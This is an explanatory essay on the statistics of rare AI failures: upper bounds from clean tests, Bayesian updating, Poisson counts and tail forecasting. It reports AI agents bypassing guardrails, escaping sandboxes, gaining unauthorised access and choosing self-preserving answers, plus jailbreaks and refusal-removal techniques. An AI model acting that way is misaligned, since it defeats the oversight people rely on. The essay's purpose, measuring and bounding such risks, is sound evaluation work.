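# When supposedly rare AI failures keep recurring, what should evaluators conclude

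## What it means for an evaluation to call a failure extremely unlikely

AI developers and outside groups that check their work run evaluations, which are structured tests of how a system behaves and what people can get it to do. For a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding agents, an evaluation usually consists of an evaluation set (a collection of prompts or tasks) and a rule for deciding which outputs count as failures. Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model and with what protections. Many of the failures that worry evaluators most, such as usable help with a biological weapon or an agent tampering with its developer's systems, seldom or never appear in the tests, so evaluators describe them as very unlikely. Occasionally, a failure described this way still happens more than once.

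Evaluators who call a failure extremely unlikely may be reporting a frequency they measured in tests, a figure they extrapolated beyond the tests, or a verbal rating based on an argument. Published documents do not always make clear which, and how much a recurrence should change anyone's mind depends on which it was.

### Measured frequencies, extrapolated figures and verbal ratings

A measured frequency is the number of failures divided by the number of trials. It estimates the failure rate, which is the probability that one use, run or query produces the failure. A reader still has to know what the evaluators counted. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the example of Claude 2, whose developer, Anthropic, reported harmful answers to 4 of 328 test prompts. The scoring covered five sampled responses per prompt, or 1,640 in total, but the 4 is a count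 of prompts. Users receive responses, and readers can't calculate the rate per response from the published figures. Among nine such disclosures by leading developers, Kaur found only one result that gave both an exact numerator and an exact denominator for a rate of harm.

The choice of unit matters because a language model can refuse a prompt on one attempt and comply on the next. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports an experiment that gave each prompt to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, 20 times under varying random settings. A single response matched the majority verdict for 92.5% of prompts, so testing each prompt once would misclassify about 7.5%. A majority verdict also counts a prompt as safe even if it draws a harmful answer one time in 20.

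An extrapolated figure extends measurements into a range that no test reached. Evaluators want such figures because tests cover far fewer queries than models handle in deployment (real use, by customers or inside the company). *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. The paper's method estimates how likely each test query is to produce a bad output, fits a curve to the ten riskiest, and extends that curve to estimate how risky the worst query would be in a much larger set.

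Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) instead uses verbal ratings. Its summary grades four catastrophic risks with phrases such as "very low", "very low but not negligible" and "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty", which put the risks in a rough order without giving their probabilities. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 shows what supports such a rating. It makes four claims: current training methods are unlikely to give a model dangerous goals of its own, tests found no such goals in this model, the model could not have hidden them from the tests, and it lacks the ability to carry out ambitious harmful plans under monitoring. Several of these claims draw on test results, but the rating "very low" does not come from dividing the number of failures by the number of trials.

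A reviewer therefore checks a verbal rating by examining the argument for it. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, did this for the part of the *Risk Report* on AI that automates research. It concluded that the report did not adequately support its rating of "very low", and objected to the rigour of the reasoning and the reading of the evidence. A count of incidents also cannot contradict a verbal rating until somebody defines what the rating means. For events with little or no history, *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving likelihoods in broad bands, each perhaps a factor of ten wide. These bands are crude, but evaluators can later check whether the observed failure rate falls within them.

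### What a clean test record can support

In a hypothetical case, evaluators give an AI assistant 3,000 test queries, see no instance of a certain failure, and rate it at one per million queries answered. Some time after the company releases the assistant, the failure occurs, and later it occurs again.

The 3,000 clean trials justify something, and elementary probability fixes how much. If the failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance that n trials all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of p at which this chance has dropped to 5%, since any higher rate would produce a clean record less than one time in twenty. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and so

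p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it for samples larger than 30, to remind surgeons who reported series of operations without a death or complication that one could still happen. Kaur applies the same arithmetic to AI safety tests. If a model produces no harmful outputs on 520 prompts, the size of one widely used set, the upper bound on its rate of harmful outputs is about 1 in 174. If it produces none on 2,100 prompts, the bound is about 1 in 701.

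For the assistant, 3,000 clean trials rule out rates above about 1 in 1,000. The table shows how little they say about anything rarer.

| True failure rate | Chance that 3,000 trials all come out clean | Clean trials needed to rule out this rate at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | about 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 97% | about 300,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.7% | about 3,000,000 |

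A system that fails once in 100,000 uses would pass this test almost as reliably as one that fails once in a million. The evaluators' tests only supported a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, so they must have used extrapolation or argument to reach their rating of one in a million.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises using the upper bound as a best guess, because the rule of three is deliberately pessimistic and combining several such bounds compounds the pessimism. An old alternative, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary failure and one imaginary success to the record, which gives an estimated rate of 1 in 3,002. That is a third of the upper bound, but still more than 300 times the published figure. Small tests are still useful for more common failures. Kaur calculates that 299 clean prompts are enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100 at 95% confidence,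 and most public test sets are larger than that. Small tests are inadequate only for rare failures, which include many of the catastrophic ones.

### The assumptions that carry a claim further

Even the bound of 1 in 1,000 holds only under certain assumptions, and applying it to real use or extrapolating from it to one per million requires more assumptions. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that when such assumptions fail, the whole assessment may fail too, and that evaluators rarely write these assumptions down.

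The bound of 1 in 1,000 assumes that the trials are independent. Test writers often produce prompts by varying a modest number of templates, and a model that handles one variant safely will probably handle the others safely too. The usual correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average number of prompts in a family made from the same template and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With families of 25 and a weak correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The assistant's 3,000 trials would then give about as much information as 880 independent ones, and the bound would loosen to about 1 in 290.

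Test conditions have to resemble those of use. A test that finds no failures bounds the failure rate only for queries like the ones tested. Kaur shows that it sets no bound for any other mixture of queries unless the evaluators add an assumption linking the two, because failures may occur on queries that are rare in the test but common in use. Kaur also compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with about 9,000 real user queries and found the test prompts roughly three times as similar to one another as to the real ones. The real queries were ordinary ones, so the comparison does not show how much the test prompts differ from the requests of people who mean harm. Anthropic similarly concedes in the *Sabotage Risk Report* that its case against misbehaviour that appears only in particular contexts is weaker and depends more on exactly which scenarios it tested.

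The grader, whether a person or another model, has to detect failures. If it misses half of them, the true bound is twice the calculated one, or 1 in 500 for the assistant. The scoring rule also determines what counts as a failure. A stricter rule that flags borderline answers gives a higher rate for the same model, so two published rates are comparable only if both were scored by the same rule.

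A rating also assumes that the system stays the same, but developers retrain models, connect them to new tools and replace them within months. Anthropic based its case for Claude Opus 4.6 partly on experience with the preceding model, Claude Opus 4.5, which people had used widely without signs of dangerous goals. Anthropic states that this reasoning does not extend to all future models. It works only if the earlier model had similar training, was not dramatically less capable, and gave no significant warning signs. Evaluators have to make such an argument again for each new model.

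Anyone who extrapolates needs to know the shape of the distribution's tail, where the rarest and worst outcomes lie. Jones and colleagues assume a particular shape and give theoretical reasons for it, but they acknowledge that an evaluation set may be too small to show how the extreme tail behaves. They also assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution.

Finally, the safeguards that a rating relies on have to be switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a case in which they were not. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that screen a model's conversations and block help with biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, these did not run on the platforms where outside contractors supply feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges.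 The setting that disabled the blocking also disabled the logging, so nobody had a record of flagged conversations to review. Anthropic published its February 2026 rating during this gap and later restated that month's risk as "low" instead of "very low". A search of the old transcripts found no clearly concerning misuse, so the lapse may well have done no harm. But the February rating had relied on a protection that was partly absent, and a larger evaluation set would not have revealed that.

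### Weighing a recurrence

Bayes' rule describes how evidence should move belief between two hypotheses. In words: the odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. In symbols, for hypotheses H₁ and H₀ and evidence E:

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₀ | E) = [P(H₁) / P(H₀)] × [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₀)]

The last factor is the Bayes factor. The chance of the assistant completing its 3,000 trials without a failure is 5% if the failure rate is 1 in 1,000, and 99.7% if it is the published one in a million. The result therefore cuts the odds on the higher rate by a factor of about 20. If the higher rate is instead 1 in 100,000, the Bayes factor is 0.97 and the odds hardly change.

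A failure is stronger evidence than a clean result. Kaur compares a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 with half that rate, on a test of 520 prompts. A clean result multiplies the odds on the higher rate by 0.77, and a single failure multiplies them by 1.54. As both rates shrink in proportion, the first factor approaches 1, which is no evidence, and the second approaches 2. Repeated failures are much stronger evidence when the rates are far apart. If the assistant fails twice in its first 10,000 uses, that record is about 3,700 times more probable at a rate of 1 in 10,000 than at 1 in 1,000,000. Someone who had put the odds on the higher rate at 1 to 1,000 should now think it is the more likely of the two.

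This calculation compares two fixed rates and takes for granted that the uses are independent and that the count is right. Bayes' rule shares out belief only among the hypotheses that somebody has written down, and a hypothesis that starts at zero stays there whatever happens. For a failure that recurs after a rating of one per million, there are five main candidates:

1. The rating was right, and people use the system so heavily that even a one-in-a-million failure turns up repeatedly.
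2. The evaluators misjudged the far tail, and the true rate is higher than one per million, though better methods could estimate it.
3. The figure was accurate for the conditions of the test, and real use differs from them.
4. People are deliberately searching for ways to cause the failure, so that no fixed rate describes it.
5. The reasoning that produced the number contained a mistake, such as a false assumption or a flawed argument.

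## First view: a tiny failure rate over enormous use produces many failures

A failure that occurs once in a million uses will recur if people use the system often enough. The expected number of failures is the failure rate multiplied by the exposure, which is the number of uses in which the failure could have occurred. If the hypothetical assistant rated at one failure per million answers a billion queries, and the rating is exactly right, about 1,000 answers will contain the failure. Journalists could report a new case every day for more than two and a half years without giving evaluators any reason to revise the rating.

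The 1,000 failures would support the rating. If the true rate were two per million, a billion queries should produce about 2,000 failures, and a count near 1,000 would be practically impossible. A critic who objects that the "extremely unlikely" failure has happened 1,000 times is comparing a probability per use with a total over all uses.

The clean test result is also consistent with a failure rate of one per million, since the expected number of failures in 3,000 queries would be only 0.003. Jones and colleagues describe how a jailbreak, a method of getting a model to answer requests it is meant to refuse, might fail on thousands of attempts in an evaluation and then work within the first million attempts in deployment. With a success rate of one per million, the chance of at least one success in a million attempts is 63%.

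### How far a count can stray from its expected value

Actual counts scatter around the expected one. The Poisson distribution describes this scatter when a failure has many independent opportunities to occur and a small probability at each. Take n uses with failure rate p, and write μ for the expected count, n × p. There are about nᵏ/k! ways to choose which k of the n uses fail, where k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k. For any one such choice, the probability that those k uses fail is pᵏ, and the probability that all the others go well is about e^(−μ). Multiplying the three gives the probability of exactly k failures:

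P(k) = e^(−μ) × μᵏ / k!

The standard deviation, a measure of typical scatter, is the square root of μ. For an expected count of 1,000, it is about 32, so 95% of the time the count would lie between roughly 940 and 1,060. If some queries are riskier than others, the formula is still a good approximation with the average rate in place of p, provided that the failures are independent and each query's risk is small.

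Suppose instead that the assistant fails five times in its first million uses. The expected count is 1, and the formula gives probabilities of 36.8% for no failures, 36.8% for one, 18.4% for two, 6.1% for three and 1.5% for four. These add up to 99.6%, which leaves about 0.4% for five or more. This calculation, called a Poisson test, gives the probability of a count at least as high as the observed one if the stated rate is true.

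The probability that the published rating is right depends on the alternatives and how plausible they were beforehand, as well as on the 0.4%, so it is not itself 0.4%. The Bayes factor favours a rate of five per million over the published rating by about 57. A reviewer who had thought the two equally likely should now strongly prefer five per million, while one who had thought five per million a thousand times less likely should still prefer the published rating, but with much less confidence.

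The table applies the formula to a true rate of one per million. Its last column gives the smallest count that would arise less than 1% of the time.

| Uses | Expected failures | Chance of two or more | Count with a probability below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.005% | 1 or more |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.5% | 2 or more |
| 1 million | 1 | 26% | 5 or more |
| 10 million | 10 | 99.95% | 19 or more |
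| 1 billion | 1,000 | practically 100% | about 1,075 or more |

"It happened again" means there have been two or more failures. That would be strong evidence against the rated failure rate after 10,000 uses, but after 10 million it would be almost certain to happen even if the rating were exactly right.

Heavy use also makes the full count a more sensitive test of the rating. After a million uses, the count must reach five times its expected value to be surprising at the 1% level. After a billion, an excess of 7.5% is enough. A company that defends its rating by pointing to a billion uses therefore commits itself to a fairly exact number of failures, which anyone with a reliable count can check.

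### Coincidences in large samples

The statisticians Persi Diaconis and Frederick Mosteller made the same argument about everyday coincidences in *Methods for Studying Coincidences* (1989). They called it the law of truly large numbers, meaning that with a large enough sample, "any outrageous thing is likely to happen". If a coincidence happens to one person in a million each day, a country of 250 million people should see 250 cases a day and close to 100,000 a year.

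One of their examples is a woman who won the New Jersey lottery twice in four months. Newspapers put the odds at 1 in 17 trillion, which is roughly the chance that one particular person, buying one ticket in each of two particular lotteries, wins both. But newspapers would have reported a double winner anywhere, and millions of Americans buy lottery tickets repeatedly. The statisticians Stephen Samuels and George McCabe calculated that a double win somewhere in the United States was more likely than not over seven years, and that even over four months the chance was better than 1 in 30.

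The selection problem in the lottery example also affects the Poisson test. Companies and outside evaluators assess many models for many kinds of failure, and the public hears about the failures that recur. If 200 independent ratings of one per million are all correct, and each is for a system with a million uses, any particular system has a 0.4% chance of five or more failures. The chance that at least one of the 200 has that many is about 52%. A reviewer who picks out a rating because its failure has recurred, and then applies the 0.4% without accounting for that selection, repeats the newspapers' mistake. Reviewers can avoid it by choosing the failure before looking at the counts, or by allowing for the number of ratings that could have drawn attention.

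### Tens of thousands of incidents at AI companies

Journalists have used the argument from scale in reporting on misbehaviour by AI agents, models that act on a computer to carry out tasks. In *Scoop*, an article for the news site Axios, Mills (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents from recent months. In each, a model had done something outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as bypassing guardrails or escaping a sandbox (a closed test environment). Mills's unnamed sources added that companies do hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even a small percentage of misbehaviour can amount to tens of thousands of incidents.

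That is a fair explanation of the large total, but half a million runs produce 20,000 incidents only if 4% of them go wrong. At a failure rate of one per million, there would be only about a 40% chance of seeing even one incident in half a million runs. If the true number of runs is in the tens of millions, the failure rate is lower, but still far above one per million. The argument from scale therefore cannot show that these failures were extremely unlikely, because extremely unlikely failures would have been very few even at these volumes.

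Mills also cites the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's report on its tests of the model, for the figure that the model tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of test runs. Anthropic emphasised that these were adversarial experiments, with tasks that the model could not solve without escaping. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) also says that the company had broadened its alignment testing to include impossible tasks.

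The 1.5% is thus a rate for one unusual situation, and it applies only to the times a model meets that situation. Multiplying it by all of the company's test runs, or by all real use, would give far too high a count. Suppose, to take an invented figure, that one use in 10,000 presented the model with such a task, and that it behaved as it did in the experiments. The rate over all uses would then be 1.5 per million, or about 1,500 attempts in a billion uses. Someone would have to measure the real share before using the 1.5% to predict anything about deployment.

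The count of failures needs as much care as the exposure. The incidents Mills describes range widely in severity. They include both failed and successful attempts, and some come from tests in which the companies were trying to make the models misbehave. Some occurred in testing and others in the real world, so the number of test runs is not the right exposure for all of them. Most are not known to have caused harm outside the companies. In the same week, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". A large count of mostly harmless incidents does not directly contradict that rating, which refers to different events. The incidents may still weaken the argument behind the rating, for instance if that argument relied on models staying inside their sandboxes.

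### Small percentages of ChatGPT's users

The same arithmetic applies to OpenAI's mental health figures, which cover much more use. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated the share of ChatGPT users who show possible signs of each of three kinds of distress in a given week. The table also gives the number of people each share would represent among a billion weekly users, a total ChatGPT had passed by September 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026).

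| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per billion weekly users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 700,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.5 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.5 million |

The shares date from October 2025, so the last column assumes they have stayed the same. Some people appear in more than one row. For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also covers implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

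OpenAI called such conversations "extremely rare". Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* used the same percentages to describe millions of people each week. Both descriptions are accurate, because OpenAI was describing a share and Platformer a total. Converting one to the other requires the number of users, which changes. ChatGPT had somewhat more than 800 million weekly users when OpenAI published the shares, and OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put the figure above 900 million in February. Growth from 800 million to a billion would raise every expected count by a quarter, even if users were no more likely to be in distress than before.

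These are counts of users who may be in distress, and most of them may have received a good answer. Estimating the model's failures also requires the probability that it responds badly. OpenAI reported that an update had cut the rate of responses that fell short of its standards in difficult mental-health conversations by 65%. If that reduction lasted and the mix of conversations stayed the same, the number of such responses would have fallen by more than half despite the growth in users.

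Transluce, a research group that tests AI systems, measured bad responses more directly in August 2026 by simulating over 50,000 conversations between invented users in crisis and 77 versions of AI models. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of the conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for several older ones. Transluce designed many of the invented users as difficult edge cases, so multiplying 36% by 700,000 people would not give a sound estimate of real failures. If ChatGPT responded badly to, say, 1% of those 700,000, that would be 7,000 people a week, or seven per million users.

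The shares are uncertain because OpenAI has to find rare conversations among a vast number of ordinary ones, and it accepts some false alarms to catch a useful proportion of the real cases. A share of 0.07% means 700 people flagged per million users. If the screening wrongly flagged one unaffected user in 2,000, about 500 of those 700 would be false alarms. OpenAI warns that small differences in how it measures such conversations can greatly change the figures. The same applies to any count of rare failures that depends on automatic detection.

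### When the defence from heavy use holds

A company can defend a rating by pointing to heavy use only if someone stated a failure rate before the failures occurred. A rate calculated afterwards, by dividing the observed failures by the number of uses, will always fit those failures. It may be a good estimate for the future, but it does not test the earlier rating. A company also cannot use this defence for a verbal rating such as "very low" until someone attaches a number to it.

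Evaluators also need to know how many times people have used the system. At a failure rate of one per million uses, five failures are unremarkable if people have used the system five million times. If they have used it only 100,000 times, the probability of five or more failures at that rate is less than one in ten million. When a company does not publish its usage, its defenders and critics can each assume the figure that supports their view. Public incident databases rarely settle the matter, because they mostly record failures without the number of uses.

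Even a known exposure can mislead if the failures are not independent. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) found four cases of unauthorised access to outside systems in a search of roughly 481 million transcripts. All four occurred in tests built by the same partner, where a misconfiguration had connected the model to the open internet.

A failure rate can also be accurate and the resulting harm still unacceptable. In the example of ChatGPT's users, someone could accept the estimate of seven per million and still think that 7,000 people handled badly each week is too many. The company would still have to decide whether to reduce the risk, even though the evaluators had estimated it correctly.

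The problem is more serious when a single failure could be catastrophic, the case that most concerns Jones and colleagues. A failure rate of one per billion gives a 63% chance of at least one failure over a billion uses. Keeping that chance below 1% would require a rate of about 1 in 100 billion. By the rule of three, evaluators would need about 300 billion failure-free trials to establish such a rate by testing alone.

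## Second view: the far tail was estimated badly and can be estimated better

According to the second view, a failure that recurs after being rated at one per million uses shows that evaluators misjudged the far tail and should respond with better statistics. Evaluators who only count clean trials need about 3 million of them to support such a rating. On this view, they can manage with far fewer, because a pass-or-fail count discards most of the information in a test.

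Two queries can each draw a refusal when evaluators try them once, even though one might produce a harmful answer in 1 attempt out of 200 and the other in 1 out of a billion. Jones and colleagues call this rate the query's elicitation probability. Evaluators can measure it by sampling many answers to the same query. If the output they are looking for is a fixed piece of text, they can also calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to each token (a word or part of a word) in that text. The failure rate is the average elicitation probability over all the queries that users send.

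Testing one answer per request can miss many of the requests that a model will sometimes answer harmfully. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 313 harmful requests with no jailbreak attached. When they generated one answer per request by choosing the most likely token at each step, Llama 3.1 8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Across the five models, the share of requests that drew a harmful answer ranged from 0.3% to 16.6% with the single answer and from 17.9% to 99.5% with 10,000 samples.

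### A straight line through the ten riskiest queries

The forecasting method of Jones and colleagues uses these probabilities to estimate the risk of queries that nobody has tested. It has five steps, with all logarithms natural:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each query in the evaluation set.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). A probability of 1 in 10,000 has a score of −2.22, 1% has −1.53 and 50% has 0.37. Scores have no upper limit, so extending a line through them can never give a probability above 100%.
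3. Take the ten highest scores and note the share of queries that score at least as high. In a set of 1,000, this share is 1/1,000 for the riskiest query, 2/1,000 for the next, and so on. Statisticians call it the survival probability, S.
4. Fit a straight line to the ten points, log S = aψ + b. The slope a is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores.
5. For n queries in deployment, set S to 1/n and solve for the score, which gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a. Convert it back into a probability to get the forecast for the riskiest of the n queries.

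The expectation of a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate floods larger than any on record. One of its central theorems concerns the largest of many independent draws. If the distribution of that maximum, suitably rescaled, settles into a stable shape as the number of draws grows, the shape belongs to one of three families. In the Gumbel family, which the method assumes, log S is close to a straight line far out in the tail. Jones and colleagues support this choice by analogy with training, where a language model's prediction error falls regularly as developers use more computation. Searching more queries for the riskiest one is also a kind of optimisation. The analogy cannot establish the shape of the tail, so the case for the method depends mainly on how accurate its forecasts are.

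In a worked example, the riskiest of 1,000 test queries fails 1 time in 10,000, and the fitted line passes through that query's point with a slope of −6. Moving from 1,000 queries to a million lowers log S by log 1,000, or 6.91. The score therefore rises by 6.91/6 = 1.15, from −2.22 to −1.07, which gives a forecast failure probability of 5.4% for the riskiest of a million queries.

The result depends heavily on the slope.

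| Fitted slope | Forecast failure probability of the riskiest query in a million |
|---|---|
| −3 | 40% |
| −4.5 | 14% |
| −6 | 5.4% |
| −9 | 1.4% |
| −12 | 0.6% |

Ten points give only a rough estimate of a slope. Even if the tail is perfectly straight, the most efficient estimate of its spread from ten scores has a typical error of about a third. A true slope of −6 could easily look like −4.5 or −9, which would change the forecast to 14% or 1.4%.

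Only one query in a million is as risky as the forecast describes, so the failure rate over all uses is much lower. Averaging the elicitation probabilities along the line with slope −6 gives about 1.2 failures per million uses. The evaluators of the hypothetical assistant could have estimated from 1,000 queries a figure close to their rating of one per million, provided they sampled each query often enough and the line continues beyond the data.

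### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, they had a model write 100,000 queries, made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000, and compared these forecasts with the results on 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. In a second set of tests, they wrote 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model, and measured how likely the model was under each prompt to choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to multiple-choice questions. The method fits a line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set. For comparison, they also fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

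| Quantity forecast | Average error of the straight line, in powers of ten | Average error of the bell curve, in powers of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the riskiest harmful query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of harmful queries above a set probability | 0.8 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output, from 1,000 test queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Probability for the riskiest system prompt | 0.06 | 0.12 |
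| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.1 |

An error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50, but many of the probabilities were so small that even an error of several powers of ten had no practical effect. The average error for the riskiest query was under two percentage points. When the team used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were correct to within a factor of ten. The straight line underestimated the riskiest query 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Extreme scores need separate treatment because, as the bell curve's results show, a curve that describes typical queries well can be badly wrong about the riskiest ones.

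Most of the misuse tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team sampled 100 to 500 real answers to each query, and the average error was only 0.17 powers of ten. No test reached the scale of real deployment, and the largest covered 500,000 queries, drawn repeatedly from the same 100,000. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but checking this would require billions of measurements. In a related experiment, their forecasts tended to be somewhat too high, and more so the further they extrapolated.

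### Light tails, heavy tails and missing groups

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, worked out mathematically where the errors come from. They compare the forecast score with the highest score that actually occurs in deployment:

forecast − actual = rank term + curvature term − occupancy term + remainder

The rank term comes from random scatter in the ten scores, which tends to make the fitted line too flat. A flatter line gives a higher forecast, so the term is positive on average for almost any choice an evaluator would make, and it grows with the distance of the extrapolation. On a straight tail with a slope of −6, a forecast from 1,000 queries to a million is too high by an average of 0.38 in score. If the riskiest query really failed 1.4% of the time, a forecast with that error would put it at 5.4%. This explains the tendency that Jones and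 colleagues noticed, and overestimating the risk is safer than underestimating it.

The curvature term appears when the tail's log-survival is not a straight line. It is exactly straight for the exponential distribution. Light tails fall faster than the exponential, and heavy tails fall more slowly. The table compares three distributions that each exceed some level once in 1,000 draws.

| Distribution | Tail | Chance of exceeding twice that level |
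|---|---|---|
| Normal (bell curve) | Light | about 1 in 3 billion |
| Exponential | Straight | 1 in 1 million |
| Pareto with exponent 3 | Heavy | 1 in 8,000 |

A test of 1,000 draws would contain about one result above the level in each case, so evaluators could hardly use it to tell the three apart. People who mistake a heavy tail for a light one will keep seeing events they thought practically impossible, such as the "25-sigma" market days that bankers reported in 2007. A light tail adds to the straight-line method's over-prediction, while a heavy tail offsets it and can turn it into under-prediction.

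The occupancy term is the most dangerous, because it always lowers the forecast relative to the actual risk. It arises when a rare group of high-risk inputs is absent from the evaluation set but present in deployment. Suppose such a group makes up 1 in 100,000 inputs. A test of 1,000 inputs misses it 99% of the time, while a million uses include it about ten times. If the assistant fails on half of those, this group alone causes about five failures per million uses. When the test misses the group, none of its ten riskiest queries come from the group, so fitting a better curve to them would not help. By the rule of three, evaluators would need about 300,000 inputs to have a 95% chance of including at least one member of the group.

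Real data can depart from a straight tail in either direction. Schwarzer and Niekum applied the method to WildChat, a collection of about a million real conversations with ChatGPT. They scored conversations on properties such as reply length and toxicity, then used 5,000 conversations to forecast the most extreme score among 50,000. On a straight tail, the average forecast would have been too high by 0.79 units, where a unit is the local spread of the tail. The actual averages ranged from 2.46 units too high, for toxicity, to 0.66 too low, for a measure of how improbable the whole reply was. The largest over-predictions came from scores whose tails end abruptly, as if at a ceiling. These scores are not failure rates, but the under-predictions mean that an evaluator cannot count on over-prediction as a safety margin without examining the tail.

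### Training a model to have a predictable tail

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model as well as measuring it. They fine-tune the model to reduce the squared error of the forecast. In their first attempts, the model often became more predictable by getting worse at everything, so they blocked any adjustment that would have raised the risk on a task.

In their first experiment, the researchers gave a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, a secret password and told it never to reveal it. About 3 in 1,000 prompts came from a group optimised to extract the password. The evaluation set of 44 prompts usually contained none from that group, while the deployment set of 891 usually contained a few. After fine-tuning, the squared forecast error on new passwords was about 60 times smaller, and the chance of a leak on the worst prompt was about 40 orders of magnitude lower. Ordinary safety training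 reduced leaks just as much, but it improved the forecasts less than 20-fold and changed the model's behaviour in normal conversations over 100 times more.

The second experiment used a program that had to reach a goal on an eight-by-eight grid. About 1.5 in 1,000 layouts were full of traps, so the evaluation set of 96 layouts seldom included one and the deployment set of 1,920 included about three. Fine-tuning cut the squared forecast error by a factor of 14, or 52 after a simple statistical correction. The program's largest shortfall from the best possible score in deployment shrank by a factor of 3.5.

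In both experiments the training data included examples of the dangerous group. The final tests used new passwords and layouts but the same kind of danger. The technique may therefore help when evaluators know about a rare group and worry that a small test will miss it. The experiments give no reason to think it would protect against a group nobody has thought of. The benefit may also shrink in larger models. With an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, the average improvement over three runs was only 1.4-fold.

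### Importance sampling

Measuring small elicitation probabilities directly takes many samples. To see a one-in-a-million answer ten times, evaluators would have to sample about 10 million answers to a single query. Importance sampling needs fewer because it draws answers from a different source, in which failures are common, and then corrects for the difference.

Angell and colleagues use an altered version of the model that refuses less often. They sample k answers from it and calculate

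estimate = (1/k) × Σ h(x) × P(x) / Q(x)

where h(x) is 1 if answer x is harmful and 0 otherwise, P(x) is the probability of that answer under the original model, and Q(x) is its probability under the altered one. Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer 1 time in 10,000 and the altered model 1 time in 10. Among 500 answers from the altered model, about 50 will be harmful. If each is a thousand times less likely under the original model, the estimate is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. With 500 answers from the original model, evaluators would see no harmful ones 95% of the time.

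In tests by Angell and colleagues, the method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, which made it practical to study the effect of wording. The team had another model write 25 innocent rewordings of each request and found that these could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several powers of ten. For one request to the model Phi-4, rewording raised the probability from about one in a million to 19%. An evaluator who tests only one wording of each request can therefore badly misjudge how rare a harmful answer is.

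The team also used extreme value theory to predict the worst risk among unseen queries, and the predictions were close. That test was fairly easy, because the unseen set was only slightly more than twice the size of the evaluation set and both consisted of rewordings of the same 309 requests.

The same idea works for inputs. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) varied the names and numbers in school mathematics problems to make about 100,000 versions of each. Failures clustered strongly. On one problem about coloured balls, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's errors occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. The paper's method samples some versions, repeatedly shifts the sampling towards values that appear in the failures, and corrects for the shift at the end. It needed up to 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling. It also separated models that ordinary tests could not,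 such as two with failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061% on one problem. Such clustering could explain some recurrences, because a failure that is rare across all inputs can be routine for a user whose work keeps producing the few inputs that trigger it.

Pernice and Aranguri published a related shortcut in May 2026. They blended the model Qwen 3 4B in varying proportions with a version whose refusals had been removed, measured how often each blend complied with harmful requests, and extrapolated the trend to the original model. They wanted to identify, among requests the model had refused 100 times in a row, those it would grant at least once in 100,000 attempts. The method matched direct sampling with up to 30 times fewer runs and outperformed importance sampling. It relies on the logarithm of the compliance rate changing linearly across blends, a pattern the researchers observed but cannot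 guarantee elsewhere.

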